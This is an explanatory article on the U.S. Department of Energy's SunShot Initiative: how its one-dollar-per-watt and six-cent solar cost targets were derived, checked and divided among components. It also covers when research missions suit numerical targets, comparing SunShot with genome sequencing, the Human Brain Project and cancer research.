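# The SunShot Initiative and numerical targets for research missions, from solar power to AI safety

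## What SunShot was and how the cost of solar power is measured

The SunShot Initiative was a research program of the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) that aimed to make solar electricity as cheap as electricity from conventional power plants by 2020. Energy Secretary Steven Chu set out its details on February 4, 2011. The name plays on "moon shot", President Kennedy's 1960s plan to land a man on the Moon. Solar power supplied less than 0.1% of U.S. electricity in 2010, largely because it cost too much.

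The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) announcement *DOE Pursues SunShot Initiative to Achieve Cost Competitive Solar Energy by 2020* (2011) described the goal as cutting the total cost of photovoltaic (PV) systems, which turn sunlight into electricity, by about 75%. For large plants this meant roughly $1 per watt of capacity, which DOE equated with roughly 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. (A kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour.) At that price, solar had to compete without subsidies before the end of the decade. The 6 cents had to cover equipment, labor and the developer's profit margin, according to pv magazine's *US to cut installation costs to $1/watt with SunShot initiative*. American retail customers were then paying nearly 10 cents on average, but large plants sell at wholesale, where prices are lower.

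DOE divided the work into four "pillars": solar cells and arrays, electronics, manufacturing, and the business of designing, permitting and installing a system. The fourth is unusual for a research program because it includes work such as getting town halls to process permits online. DOE's Solar Energy Technologies Office (the "solar office") ran SunShot, with help from elsewhere in the department. SunShot's first director, the materials scientist Ramamoorthy Ramesh, described it as a joint effort of the Office of Science, the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, and ARPA-E, the agency for high-risk energy research (*The DOE SunShot Initiative*). ARPA-E had also co-written the 2010 white paper behind the one-dollar figure.

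In February 2012 DOE published the *SunShot Vision Study*, which modeled what would happen to the American grid if the target prices were met. In 2016 it issued eight midpoint reports and set a first goal for 2030, and on September 12, 2017 it announced that utility-scale solar had reached 6 cents, three years early. These dates come from DOE's own history of the program, *The SunShot Initiative*. DOE tightened the 2030 goal in March 2021. A new Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation has since absorbed the renewables office, which included the solar office (Northey, *DOE doc reveals renewables office reorg*, 2026). By mid-2026 the solar and wind offices had merged into an Integrated Energy Systems Office, and DOE's list of that office's research areas includes no cost target. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, whose models and cost reports DOE relied on throughout, is now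 the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut its funding by 52% (pv magazine, *Trump DOE proposes 52% budget cut for National Laboratory of the Rockies*, 2026). In September 2026 DOE launched a $12 million research fund for solar panels to be used in space (Casey, *US DOE launches US$12 million R&D fund for space-based solar power*, 2026).

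### What the money buys

A solar cell is a thin piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Light knocks electrons loose in it, and an electric field inside the cell drives them to the contacts as direct current (DC). A factory links many cells together and seals them to make a module, commonly called a solar panel. The grid carries alternating current (AC), so a plant also needs power electronics: an inverter to convert DC to AC and a transformer to bring the electricity to the right voltage. Everything else, including the racks, wiring, land, installation work and permit fees, is called the "balance of system".

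Sources define "balance of system" differently. DOE counted power electronics separately from it, while other writers include everything except the module. The category overlaps with "soft costs", which are the costs other than hardware, such as permits, sales, labor, overhead and finance. No two sources seem to define soft costs in quite the same way either. Anyone comparing two cost breakdowns should first check which costs each one puts in each category.

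Modules sold for about $1.50 to $2 per watt in 2010, and a complete large plant cost about $4 per watt. Even with free modules, a plant would have cost $2 or more per watt, double the SunShot target. DOE therefore set its target for the price of the whole system and included permitting in the research program.

Large plants were one of three markets. A home system is typically 3 to 5 kilowatts. A commercial system, on the flat roof of a big store for instance, runs from tens of kilowatts to a few megawatts (a megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts). Utility-scale plants stand on the ground, sell their power to the grid and range from a few megawatts to hundreds. DOE gave each market its own target, in 2010 dollars:

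| Market | 2010 benchmark ($ per watt) | 2020 forecast without SunShot's price cuts | 2020 SunShot target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 6.00 | 3.78 | 1.50 |
| Commercial | 5.00 | 3.36 | 1.25 |
| Utility-scale | 4.00 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

Each target is exactly a quarter of its 2010 benchmark. The benchmark for home systems is higher because they are small, because modules pass through several distributors who each add a markup, and because installers spend heavily on finding customers. But a home system can cost more and still compete, because it replaces electricity the household would otherwise buy at the retail price, whereas a utility-scale plant has to compete with other power plants at wholesale prices. The well-known target of a dollar per watt applied only to utility-scale PV. DOE had a further target for concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to make heat that runs a turbine.

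The middle column, DOE's reference case, helps show how ambitious the target was. DOE projected that utility-scale prices would fall by 37% over the decade without a SunShot breakthrough. Meeting the target required a further cut of $1.51 per watt, and DOE called its targets "very aggressive, but technically possible".

The $4 starting point was a benchmark, meaning a modeled price for a typical system. The *SunShot Vision Study* puts the best large plants of late 2010 at about $3 per watt and the average at about $3.80. At the launch, pv magazine cited a range from the market research firm GTM Research of $3.50 to more than $7, which included some commercial rooftops. Reaching $1 is a 67% cut from $3 and an 86% cut from $7. The dollar figure is therefore the better half of the goal to hold anyone to, because the percentage depends on which plant one starts from.

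### Dollars per watt

Dollars per watt is the installed cost of a system divided by its peak output. A plant that costs $100 million and has a peak output of 100 megawatts costs $1 per watt. Laboratories rate the peak output of modules under standard test conditions, which fix the brightness of the light and the temperature of the cells. A real plant produces less than its peak output most of the time, and nothing at night.

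DOE's PV figures are per watt of direct current (DC), measured at the modules. Developers often install more module capacity than the inverters can convert to alternating current (AC). For example, a $130 million plant with 130 megawatts of modules and 100 megawatts of inverters costs $1.00 per watt DC, or $1.30 per watt AC. A price per watt is of little use for checking a target unless it is labeled DC or AC.

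The cost per watt falls when a system costs less to build or produces more watts. If modules that convert 15% of sunlight into electricity are replaced with modules of the same size and price that convert 20%, the system produces a third more watts with the same racks, land and labor. The cost per watt of the entire system falls by a quarter, so research on cell efficiency can also reduce the cost per watt of steel and labor.

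Dollars per watt doesn't account for how much electricity a plant produces. If identical plants in Phoenix and New York City cost the same to build, they have the same price per watt, but the Phoenix plant will produce more electricity each year, so its electricity can be sold for less.

### Cents per kilowatt-hour

The levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) fills that gap. It is the lifetime cost of a plant spread over the electricity that the plant produces, or, put differently, the lowest price per kilowatt-hour at which the project breaks even. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE) Calculator Documentation* gives a simple version. Since sunlight is free, the fuel terms drop out, and so does the small term for costs that vary with output:

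LCOE = (capital recovery factor × installed cost + yearly operating cost) / (8,760 × capacity factor)

The top line is what one kilowatt of plant costs per year. Building costs come all at once, so the capital recovery factor turns them into equal yearly payments, much as a bank does with a mortgage. With an interest rate i and a life of n years:

capital recovery factor = i(1 + i)^n / ((1 + i)^n − 1)

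At 7% over 30 years this comes to about 0.08, so every $1,000 of building cost becomes $80 a year.

The denominator is the number of kilowatt-hours that kilowatt of capacity produces per year, which is 8,760 (the hours in a year) times the capacity factor. The capacity factor is the plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A solar plant runs for about half the hours of the year, but mostly at part power, so its capacity factor is less than half. The capacity factor depends on local sunshine and on whether the modules turn to follow the sun.

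In round numbers, a hypothetical plant might have an installed cost of $1,000 per kilowatt ($1 per watt), a recovery factor of 0.08, operating costs of $10 per kilowatt per year, and a capacity factor of 18%.

- Yearly cost: 0.08 × $1,000 + $10 = $90
- Yearly output: 8,760 × 0.18 = 1,577 kilowatt-hours
- LCOE: $90 / 1,577 = 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour

That is DOE's "roughly 6 cents". If the same plant were somewhere sunnier and its modules tracked the sun, its capacity factor would rise to 28%. With nothing else changed, output would rise to 2,453 kilowatt-hours and the LCOE would fall to 3.7 cents, even though the technology would be no cheaper.

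The formula is crude but gives sensible answers. With DOE's 2010 figures for a utility-scale plant ($4,000 per kilowatt, plus about $20 per kilowatt a year in operating costs) and the same 0.08 and 18%, it gives 21.6 cents. DOE's fuller calculation for 2010 gave 18 to 24 cents without subsidies for such plants in Phoenix and New York City.

So the one-dollar and six-cent targets are equivalent only under particular assumptions about sunshine and finance. With the 28% capacity factor, a plant could cost $1.71 per watt and still deliver power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, but with the 18% capacity factor it could cost no more than $1.06 per watt. A program with both targets could therefore meet one and miss the other. This matters for the 2017 announcement, which was about the cost per kilowatt-hour.

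Interest rates have an effect nearly as large. If only the 7% rate in the first example changes, the LCOE is 4.3 cents at 4% and 7.4 cents at 10%, even though the technology is the same. The laboratory warns that the choice of rate can bias a comparison toward one option or another.

The simple formula also leaves out some costs. DOE assumed that output falls by 1% a year as modules age, which alone would raise the 5.7 cents to about 6.3 if the 18% is the first year's figure. It also assumed that owners replace their inverters during the plant's 30-year life. The formula omits taxes too; the laboratory's more complete equation has the same form but replaces the recovery factor with a "fixed charge rate" that includes them.

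The LCOE also depends on whether subsidies are counted. In 2010, a 30% federal tax credit lowered the LCOE of a home system from 22–28 cents to 15–20 cents. SunShot's goal was for solar power to compete without subsidies, so an LCOE that includes the credit can't be used to show that it succeeded.

### Why a target for cost

A research mission is a coordinated research program directed at a stated goal by a stated date. The Moon landing is the usual model, and DOE invited the comparison. Like the Moon program, SunShot had a public goal and a deadline, so an outsider could tell whether the government had missed it. But the government ran the Moon program itself and could meet its goal with a single landing. DOE does not build or sell solar plants, so its goal of a dollar per watt depended on the prices private companies charged, and in 2010 the United States supplied only 6% of the world's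 modules.

DOE could have set a spending target instead, such as the $425 million that Chu requested for SunShot in the fiscal 2012 budget, according to *SunShot initiative targets grid-parity PV by 2020* (2011), a report by the trade site Optics.org. But Congress can meet a spending target by passing a budget, whether or not the research works.

There were also targets for the amount of clean power. Little more than a week before the launch, President Obama had called for 80% of U.S. electricity to come from clean sources by 2035. A government can reach a goal like that by paying enough people to build plants, even if the technology gets no cheaper. The *Vision Study*'s figure of 302 gigawatts of PV by 2030 (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts) is a projection rather than a target. DOE used a model to calculate how much solar would be built at the SunShot prices.

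Scientific discoveries are hard to schedule and may not lower the price of solar power, although a target for one would have suited the laboratories best. By 2012, for example, researchers had built cells that converted 43.5% of sunlight into electricity, compared with 14% to 16% for standard silicon modules. But the more efficient cells were too expensive to use on the ground without mirrors or lenses to concentrate light on them.

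A cost target lets a program manager compare different ways of saving money. Ten cents per watt saved on permits counts as much as ten cents saved on silicon, so the manager can fund whichever looks easier. The target is also close to DOE's ultimate goal, which was for people to buy solar power because it was cheap. Its weakness is that prices also change for reasons unrelated to research. After decades of decline, module prices rose between 2005 and 2008 because demand exceeded supply and refined silicon became expensive. By 2010 producers had expanded and prices were back on their old trend. A solar cost target covering those years would have made the research appear to fail at first and then succeed.

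## Deciding whether a research problem can be given a numerical target

Buyers and sellers of solar equipment already quoted prices per watt when DOE chose its target. Most research problems have no such number, and a funder has to decide whether inventing one makes sense.

After the Moon landing, Americans often asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon couldn't solve the problems of its poorest city districts. Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, took up that question in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he observed that medicine had learned to prevent or cure many deadly diseases, while the way we educate children had hardly improved. He called global warming a prime example of a problem that badly needs new technology but has been slow to get it. That same year, DOE launched SunShot to work on one narrow part of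 the climate problem, the price of solar electricity, which suits a numerical target much better than the whole problem does.

### Three rules for technological fixes

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, published "Three rules for technological fixes" in *Nature*. A technological fix is a technology that solves a social problem without requiring many people to change their behavior. Nelson and Sarewitz compare vaccines with the teaching of reading in their argument, which ASU News summarizes in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

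Their first rule is that the technology must itself contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that decide whether someone catches the disease, so it works even when a badly run health system delivers it. Knowledge about reading depends on training, incentives and the organization of schools to have an effect, and each of these can go wrong.

The second rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. When the benefit is plain, doctors, parents, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate without settling their other disagreements. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, gives the example of polio, which fell from almost 58,000 cases in a single year in the early 1950s to none in 2000 in the United States. He thinks self-driving cars and artificial intelligence do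 much worse on these rules. Face masks are harder to judge than vaccines because, as *The Vaccine Exception* in Issues in Science and Technology points out, their benefit depends on the material, the fit and how close other people are standing.

According to the third rule, research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists. With such a core, laboratories can reproduce one another's results and build on them. The core does not have to come from theory. The first vaccine, developed more than two centuries ago, came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom.

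When a problem fails the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson ask governments to describe research on it honestly, as a search for basic knowledge that may bring benefits only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing. They don't conclude that governments should stop funding this research.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, discovered the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard core to work from. The three researchers treat the rules as a way to screen out poor bets. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the scores so that a zero on any rule makes the result zero.

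Multiplying the scores meets their conditions. A technology that scores 0.9 on all three rules gets 0.73. If one of those scores drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08, although the average would still be 0.63. The choice of formula matters because, when the scores are multiplied, two strong ones can't make up for a very weak one. The battery would have scored near zero, so a low score is a reason not to promise a result by a date, but it doesn't prove the result is impossible.

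### Who will use the result

*Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) argues that the Moon program and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, are the wrong models for today's problems. In both cases the government agency that paid for the technology was also its user, and the program ended once the technology worked. A new energy technology has to win over companies and households that may not have paid for any of the research, and compete with established technologies backed by powerful economic interests.

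For that reason, Foray and colleagues recommend steady support for improving technologies rather than a search for one breakthrough, along with policies that create demand. They also want stable goals and funding, because private firms are reluctant to invest alongside a government that may soon change its plans. A public target with a date might help provide that stability if the next administration keeps it.

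### Six questions to ask first

Sarewitz and Nelson ask whether research is likely to solve a problem, and Foray and colleagues ask how to design a program. None of them set out to say when a mission should have a numerical target. The following checklist combines ideas from both and adds two questions suggested by SunShot.

1. Does the number track what is wanted? This adapts the rule about cause and effect. A useful test is to imagine that the number improves and nothing else does, and to ask whether the funder would be satisfied. Pressure to hit a number can also make it a worse measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.
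2. Can outsiders measure it? The rule about uncontroversial criteria is the source, but the word "outsiders" is an addition, because the people who run a program have an interest in its success. Measurement can be difficult even for ordinary products. Foray and colleagues cite a prize for fuel-efficient cars whose organizers revised the winning criteria several times.
3. Is there an agreed baseline? This one is new, although the lecture slides *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how* come close in asking for criteria that are clear and stable. Without a baseline, a percentage cut means little, as the spread of solar prices in 2010 showed.
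4. Can it be divided into parts? This also comes from SunShot rather than from the literature on technological fixes. Costs add up, so a manager can give each team a share and see which team is behind.
5. Is there a plausible route to it? Here the source is the rule about a standardized core. DOE could start from silicon modules that factories were already making, at prices it already expected to fall.
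6. Will someone use the result once it is reached? This is the point that Foray and colleagues make about the Moon program.

Some of these questions matter more than others. If the number doesn't track the goal, or if only the program's own staff can measure it, the funder should not set a numerical target. A missing baseline is easier to fix, because the funder can pay someone to measure it first and set the target a year later. A number that nobody can divide into parts may still be useful for judging the program at the end, but it won't help much in running it. If there is no plausible route to the target, any deadline is a guess, though the funder can still record progress.

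### The genome, the brain and cancer

The cost of sequencing a human genome, which means reading its roughly three billion chemical letters, passes the test about as well as solar does. In 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), began funding new sequencing technology to reach a cost of $100,000 per genome and then, within about ten years, $1,000. The institute collected costs from the sequencing centers it funded, counting labor, chemicals and machines. The cost per genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $10 million in early 2007, then fell much faster with new machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The equipment maker Illumina announced a $1,000 genome in January 2014, though a customer had to buy ten machines for about $10 million to get that price. The institute's own figure was still a little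 under $1,500 at the end of 2015, and it fell below $1,000 by the end of the decade.

Laboratories hit the target, perhaps a few years late, after the cost of sequencing fell by far more than SunShot's factor of four. Cheap sequences with many errors would be worth little, so the institute assumed in its figures that newer machines read each letter about 30 times, compared with six for the old ones. It left out the cost of working out what a sequence means for a patient, so the target was better suited to making sequencing cheap than to improving medicine.

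The Human Brain Project is the opposite case. The European Commission selected it in January 2013 as one of two ten-year flagship projects. EPFL, the Swiss university where the project's founder worked, described the goal in its announcement, *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding*, as reconstructing the brain piece by piece in supercomputer models. The Society for Neuroscience's *Q&A* (2014) with a Commission officer put the budget at €1.2 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

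The project's founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. This goal could have been expressed as a number of neurons, since a human brain has about 86 billion and anyone can count the neurons in a model. But a model with the right number of neurons might still behave nothing like a brain, so the count fails the first question on the list.

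The project did not simulate a whole brain. According to Scientific American, it produced 3D maps of about 200 brain regions and a map of about 5 million neurons in one part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. It also led to a trial with 356 people in French hospitals, testing whether computer models can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. This is useful science, but it is hard to say how much of the goal it achieved.

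It is also hard to say which goal the Human Brain Project should be judged by. An early outline from the project promised to build the technologies needed "to simulate and understand the human brain". When the project ended, it cited a 2012 statement about laying the "technical foundation" for a new kind of brain research and declared that it had delivered, which may well be true by that standard. In 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting its management and direction, and an independent committee then recommended that it state its scientific goals more clearly. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, funders who reward ambition should expect researchers to propose goals like simulating the human brain.

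The war on cancer had a much better measure but still missed its target. The National Cancer Act, which President Nixon signed in December 1971, gave the National Cancer Institute more money and independence but set no numerical target. In the mid-1980s the institute set a target of halving the American cancer death rate by 2000. The usual measure is deaths per 100,000 people per year, adjusted for age because cancer mostly kills older people and the population is aging. That rate rose until 1991. In 2000 it was less than 10% below its 1991 peak, and by the early 2020s it was about a third below.

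The cancer death rate tracks what people want, and outsiders can check it. The share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, by contrast, can rise without anyone living longer. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If screening finds his tumor at 63 instead of 67, he survives seven years after diagnosis instead of three and counts as a success, though he still dies at 70.

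Cancer research had no clear route to its target, because cancer is many diseases and treatments that work on one often do nothing for another. Nelson notes that medical progress has been very uneven, with most diseases caused by microorganisms now preventable or curable. Vaccines gave researchers a basic method to improve and use against many infections, but cancer research had no comparable method that worked across cancers. Falling tobacco use also accounts for a good part of the later decline in cancer deaths, so even a halved death rate wouldn't have shown that laboratory research had succeeded.

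| Question | Solar price | Genome cost | Brain simulation | Cancer death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks what is wanted? | Mostly | For sequencing | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can measure it? | Yes | Yes | Only the neuron count | Yes |
| Agreed baseline? | Roughly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Divides into parts? | Yes | Yes | By topic, without a common unit | By type of cancer |
| Plausible route? | Yes | Yes, but a long one | No | For some cancers |
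| Users for the result? | Plant developers | Laboratories | Researchers | Patients and doctors |

### Whether a number narrows research too early

Many scientists distrust targets of any kind. Foray and colleagues describe a long dispute over how the NIH should spend its money. Members of Congress and disease advocacy groups want programs aimed narrowly at promising treatments. Prominent biomedical researchers answer that nobody can identify an effective cure without first understanding the disease, so most of the money should go to basic research. In their view, a target makes managers choose among approaches before anyone knows enough to choose well. John Ngai, who directs the NIH's brain research program, told Scientific American that big science "is not always about moonshots", especially when the steps toward a major goal are uncertain.

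Unlike some targets, a cost target leaves the method open. People pursuing a dollar per watt could work on the cells, the racks or the permits, and those pursuing the $1,000 genome could choose how to read DNA. Foray and colleagues report a study of government purchasing in which Charles Edquist and Jon Mikel Zabala-Iturriagagoitia examined six cases and concluded that governments do better when they specify what a product must achieve than when they specify its technical details. The Human Brain Project, by contrast, committed itself to a method, simulation, before scientists had agreed on what it should achieve.

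But the reply addresses only the method, and a target also has a deadline. A manager with nine years to reach a dollar per watt has good reason to prefer silicon, which factories already produce, to a material that barely works in the laboratory. This preference for existing technology grows stronger if established companies help set the agenda, since Foray and colleagues find that programs influenced by such companies tend to favor near-term improvements. Foray and colleagues argue that public programs should pay for several competing approaches when the best path is uncertain. A funder who sets a cost target can do this by reserving part of the budget for work that has no chance of lowering costs before the deadline.

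## How the one-dollar-per-watt target was derived and divided among components

The one-dollar target comes from a 28-page discussion paper, the Department of Energy's *$1/W Photovoltaic Systems* (2010). DOE staff wrote it for a workshop in Washington that August, six months before SunShot launched, with a first-page disclaimer that it did not represent government policy. Some of its numbers are inconsistent, but DOE kept the main ones, which show how an office can use the price of electricity to set a budget for glass and mounting racks.

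### From the price of electricity to the price of a plant

DOE wanted solar to compete with the wholesale price of electricity without further subsidies. Lushetsky, who managed DOE's solar program, put that price at 5.72 cents per kilowatt-hour on average in his talk on the workshop's first day, *The Prospect for $1/Watt Electricity from Solar* (2010).

In a 2012 speech, which DOE published as *SunShot Summit* (2016), Energy Secretary Steven Chu said solar should match natural gas plants whose fuel costs about $4 per million British thermal units (BTU). An efficient gas plant burns roughly 7,000 BTU to make a kilowatt-hour, so the fuel would cost about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, not including the cost of the plant.

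Going by the earlier example, a solar plant that has to sell power at 5.72 cents per kilowatt-hour can cost about one dollar per watt. The plant in that example cost a dollar per watt, had an 18% capacity factor, and produced electricity for 5.7 cents. The example used round numbers rather than DOE's own inputs, but DOE similarly equated a dollar per watt with 5 to 6 cents. DOE expected solar at that price to compete with wholesale power nearly everywhere in the country.

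Zweibel (2005) had already made this conversion in *The Terawatt Challenge for Thin-Film PV*, estimating that plants costing $1 to $1.20 per watt would produce electricity for about 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in Kansas City, which has average American sunshine. He was writing about thin-film modules, whose semiconductor layer is about a hundredth as thick as a standard silicon cell.

DOE also had to estimate how close the industry would get to the target on its own. Large plants had cost $8 per watt in 2004, and the white paper predicted bids below $3.50 by the end of 2010. It forecast $2.20 by 2016 if the government started no new program, and said prices were unlikely to fall much further without "dramatically new ideas". It argued for a research mission to close the remaining $1.20 gap to the $1 target.

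To estimate what closing that gap would be worth, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory modeled the American power system with and without dollar-per-watt solar. It assumed in both cases that the 30% federal tax credit would end after 2016. With solar at a dollar per watt by 2020, PV supplied 14% of U.S. electricity in 2030, compared with 1% otherwise, and capacity reached 389 gigawatts instead of 40. Average electricity prices were only 2% lower, and carbon dioxide emissions from power plants were 9% lower. In the model, solar mostly replaced natural gas, whose output in 2030 was a third lower, while coal's was only 4% lower.

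The 14% is a rough figure. The modelers took the costs of coal, gas and nuclear plants from an engineering firm, and the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) had not reviewed those costs. DOE's 2012 *Vision Study* put PV's share of 2030 demand at 11%.

### Dividing the dollar

The Department of Energy split the cost of a utility-scale plant with silicon modules into three parts, in dollars per watt:

| Component | 2010 estimate | 2016 forecast | Target | Cut from 2010 |
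|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 1.70 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 71% |
| Balance of system and installation | 1.48 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 73% |
| Power electronics | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 55% |
| Total | 3.40 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 71% |

DOE staff called the split preliminary. The appendices list 48 cents for the module, 44 cents for the balance of system and 8 cents for the power electronics, which also add up to a dollar. Each figure is the component's 2016 forecast divided by 2.2, the factor by which the cost of the whole plant still had to fall. DOE staff probably divided all three forecasts by the same factor and later rounded the results to 50, 40 and 10.

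A proportional split assumes that every component is equally easy to make cheaper, which is rarely true. It's a sensible placeholder when nobody has better information, but a team that receives a budget of 50 cents per watt shouldn't take it as evidence that anyone can make a module for that amount.

In the *Vision Study*, DOE kept the rounded split for large plants and added splits for rooftops. A home system's module could cost 54 cents per watt and its power electronics 12 cents, both barely more than for a large plant. Almost all the extra money allowed for rooftops was for the balance of system (mounting, labor, permits and sales), which could cost 84 cents for a home system, compared with 40 for a large plant.

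Upkeep has no share of the dollar because it isn't part of the price of a new plant. The white paper includes it in a table of costs per kilowatt-hour, where it falls from 1.3 cents in 2010 to 0.3 cents at the target. If a plant cost a dollar per watt but needed as much upkeep as a 2010 plant, its electricity would cost about a cent per kilowatt-hour more than DOE planned, and a program judged only on dollars per watt could miss the difference.

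### What each share had to pay for

DOE divided the module's 50 cents into 23 cents for materials, 10 for capital, 6 for labor and 11 for manufacturers' margins. It did this openly by proportion, using the breakdown it expected for silicon modules in 2016. (The white paper has two breakdowns for 2010 itself, and one of them adds up to $2.41 instead of $1.70.)

Each amount can be turned into something that a factory manager would recognize:

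- **Capital.** If a manufacturer writes off its factory over seven years, 10 cents per watt pays for a factory costing 70 cents per watt of yearly output. New factories cost $1 to $2 per watt at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.
- **Labor.** Lushetsky calculated that 6 cents per watt would pay for 120 full-time workers at $50,000 a year in a factory making 100 megawatts of modules a year.
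- **Materials.** The 23 cents comes to about $68 per square meter of module, if the module converts 29% of sunlight into electricity. Glass, the plastic that seals the cells and the backing sheet already cost about $18 of that.
- **Margins.** Separate companies often refined the silicon, sliced it into wafers, made the cells and assembled the modules, and each added a profit. In 2010 the margins on wafers, cells and modules came to 62 cents per watt, more than the whole target for a finished module.

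The 29% efficiency assumed in the materials budget is the theoretical limit for a standard silicon cell, and DOE called it "extremely ambitious". At 25% efficiency, the same 23 cents per watt allows only $58 of materials per square meter. At 14.4%, which was typical of silicon modules in 2010, it allows $33, and more than half of that would go to glass and plastic.

For the balance of system, the Department of Energy thought it would have to cut installation labor to about 5 cents per watt and mounting hardware to about 20 cents. A modern 20-megawatt plant covered about 150 acres and took 100 people six months to install. Department staff compared this with farming, where a combine can harvest 200 acres in a day, and imagined machines that would drive the posts, fit the racks, place the modules and connect them in one pass. They also considered rolling flexible modules out across a field,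 as strawberry growers do with plastic sheeting. Electrical work could take more than three-quarters of the labor hours on a large plant, and an electrician cost about $73 an hour, so snap-together connectors could save more than faster digging.

The power electronics were a small part of the price but caused much of the maintenance. An inverter lasted 10 to 15 years in a plant meant to run for 30, so the owner had to buy at least one more. Inverters also wasted about 4% of the electricity. One DOE proposal was to use semiconductors such as silicon carbide, which can switch current on and off much faster than silicon at high voltage. Faster switching allows a smaller transformer, and DOE estimated that the core transformer of a large inverter could shrink from 8,000 pounds to less than 100.

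### Why the parts depend on one another

The component targets for a solar plant aren't fully separate jobs that can each go to a different team, because a builder pays for many things by the square meter, while the target is set in dollars per watt.

Under standard test conditions, a square meter of module receives 1,000 watts of sunlight. A module with 15% efficiency turns this into 150 watts, and one with 25% efficiency into 250 watts. So if mounting costs $50 per square meter, it adds $50 / 150 = 33 cents per watt with the first module and $50 / 250 = 20 cents with the second. In general:

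cost per watt = cost per square meter / (1,000 × efficiency)

The $50 comes from the white paper, where it covers mounting, wiring and related hardware. Installation labor and overhead add $54 per square meter, and permits, design and management add $24, which makes $128 in all. This is what the costs come to at different efficiencies:

| Module efficiency | Watts per square meter | Mounting and wiring at $50 | Whole balance of system at $128 |
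|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 33 cents per watt | 85 cents per watt |
| 20% | 200 | 25 cents per watt | 64 cents per watt |
| 25% | 250 | 20 cents per watt | 51 cents per watt |
| 29% | 290 | 17 cents per watt | 44 cents per watt |

The last column is slightly simplified, since a permit costs the same whatever the modules' efficiency. Still, it shows that the $128 in DOE's budget meets the 44-cent version of the target only at 29% efficiency. At 25%, the builder would have to cut these costs to $100 per square meter to reach 40 cents.

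Suppose two module teams each have a target of 50 cents per watt. Team A produces a 15% efficient module for exactly 50 cents, while Team B produces a 25% efficient module for 60 cents. With power electronics at 10 cents, Team A's plant costs 50 + 85 + 10 = 145 cents per watt and Team B's costs 60 + 51 + 10 = 121 cents. A manager who looked only at the component targets would reward Team A, even though Team B's plant is cheaper.

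Component costs also affect each other in other ways. A small inverter attached to each module makes the module more expensive but saves the electrician's time. Modules built into roofing material might cost more than ordinary ones and still save money, because the owner needs a roof anyway. DOE staff wrote that success depended on each program understanding the others' problems. A manager can account for these effects by judging each proposal by how it changes the cost of the whole plant, and using the component targets only to see where the money goes.

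Lushetsky cautioned against relying on efficiency alone. Even with 25% efficient modules, the non-module costs of a 2010 plant would still exceed a dollar per watt if nothing else improved. To get them down to 50 cents, builders also had to cut inverter and upkeep costs by 66%, wiring by half and mounting hardware by a third.

### The requirements and the barrier chart

The Department of Energy concluded from this analysis that modules would need an efficiency of at least 25% and a life of at least 30 years. The efficiency requirement follows from the arithmetic above. Modules need a long life because the owner pays for installation once and needs many years of electricity to recover the cost. In the earlier example, power costs 5.7 cents if the plant lasts 30 years and 7.6 cents if it lasts only 15.

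Besides the price target, DOE required that the materials be abundant in the Earth's crust, that the components be recyclable, and that the system meet safety and environmental standards. These conditions rule out some impractical ways of reaching a dollar per watt. A cheap module made from a rare metal, for instance, might be impossible to produce in the quantities the country needed.

No flat module on the market came close to 25%. Cadmium telluride, the leading thin-film material, reached 11% in production and 17% in the laboratory. DOE staff therefore drew up a chart of what stood in the way. It covers eight kinds of module, from ordinary silicon to organic cells made of carbon-based materials, and lists for each the barriers to 25% efficiency, to 30 years of reliable operation and to a cost of $125 per square meter. (The last is just 50 cents times 250 watts.)

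They took the method from the road maps of Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers, and sorted the barriers into four groups:

1. Manufacturers have a solution and are improving it.
2. Engineers know of a solution that factories could use.
3. Engineers know only of an interim solution.
4. Nobody knows of a solution that factories could use.

The entries are specific enough for a laboratory to work on. For single-crystal silicon, they include the loss of electric charge at the cell's front and back surfaces and the silicon wasted in sawing blocks into wafers. Thin films on a flexible backing needed a cover that would keep out moisture and survive hail. For organic cells, one barrier was making them last more than five years.

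A chart like this shows whether a plausible route exists much better than a single date does. If all the barriers on one route are in the first two groups, the remaining work is mostly engineering, and a deadline is reasonable. If a barrier is in the last group, nobody can estimate how long the necessary research will take. DOE's chart has a large gap, however, because it covers only modules, and half of the one-dollar target was for other costs.

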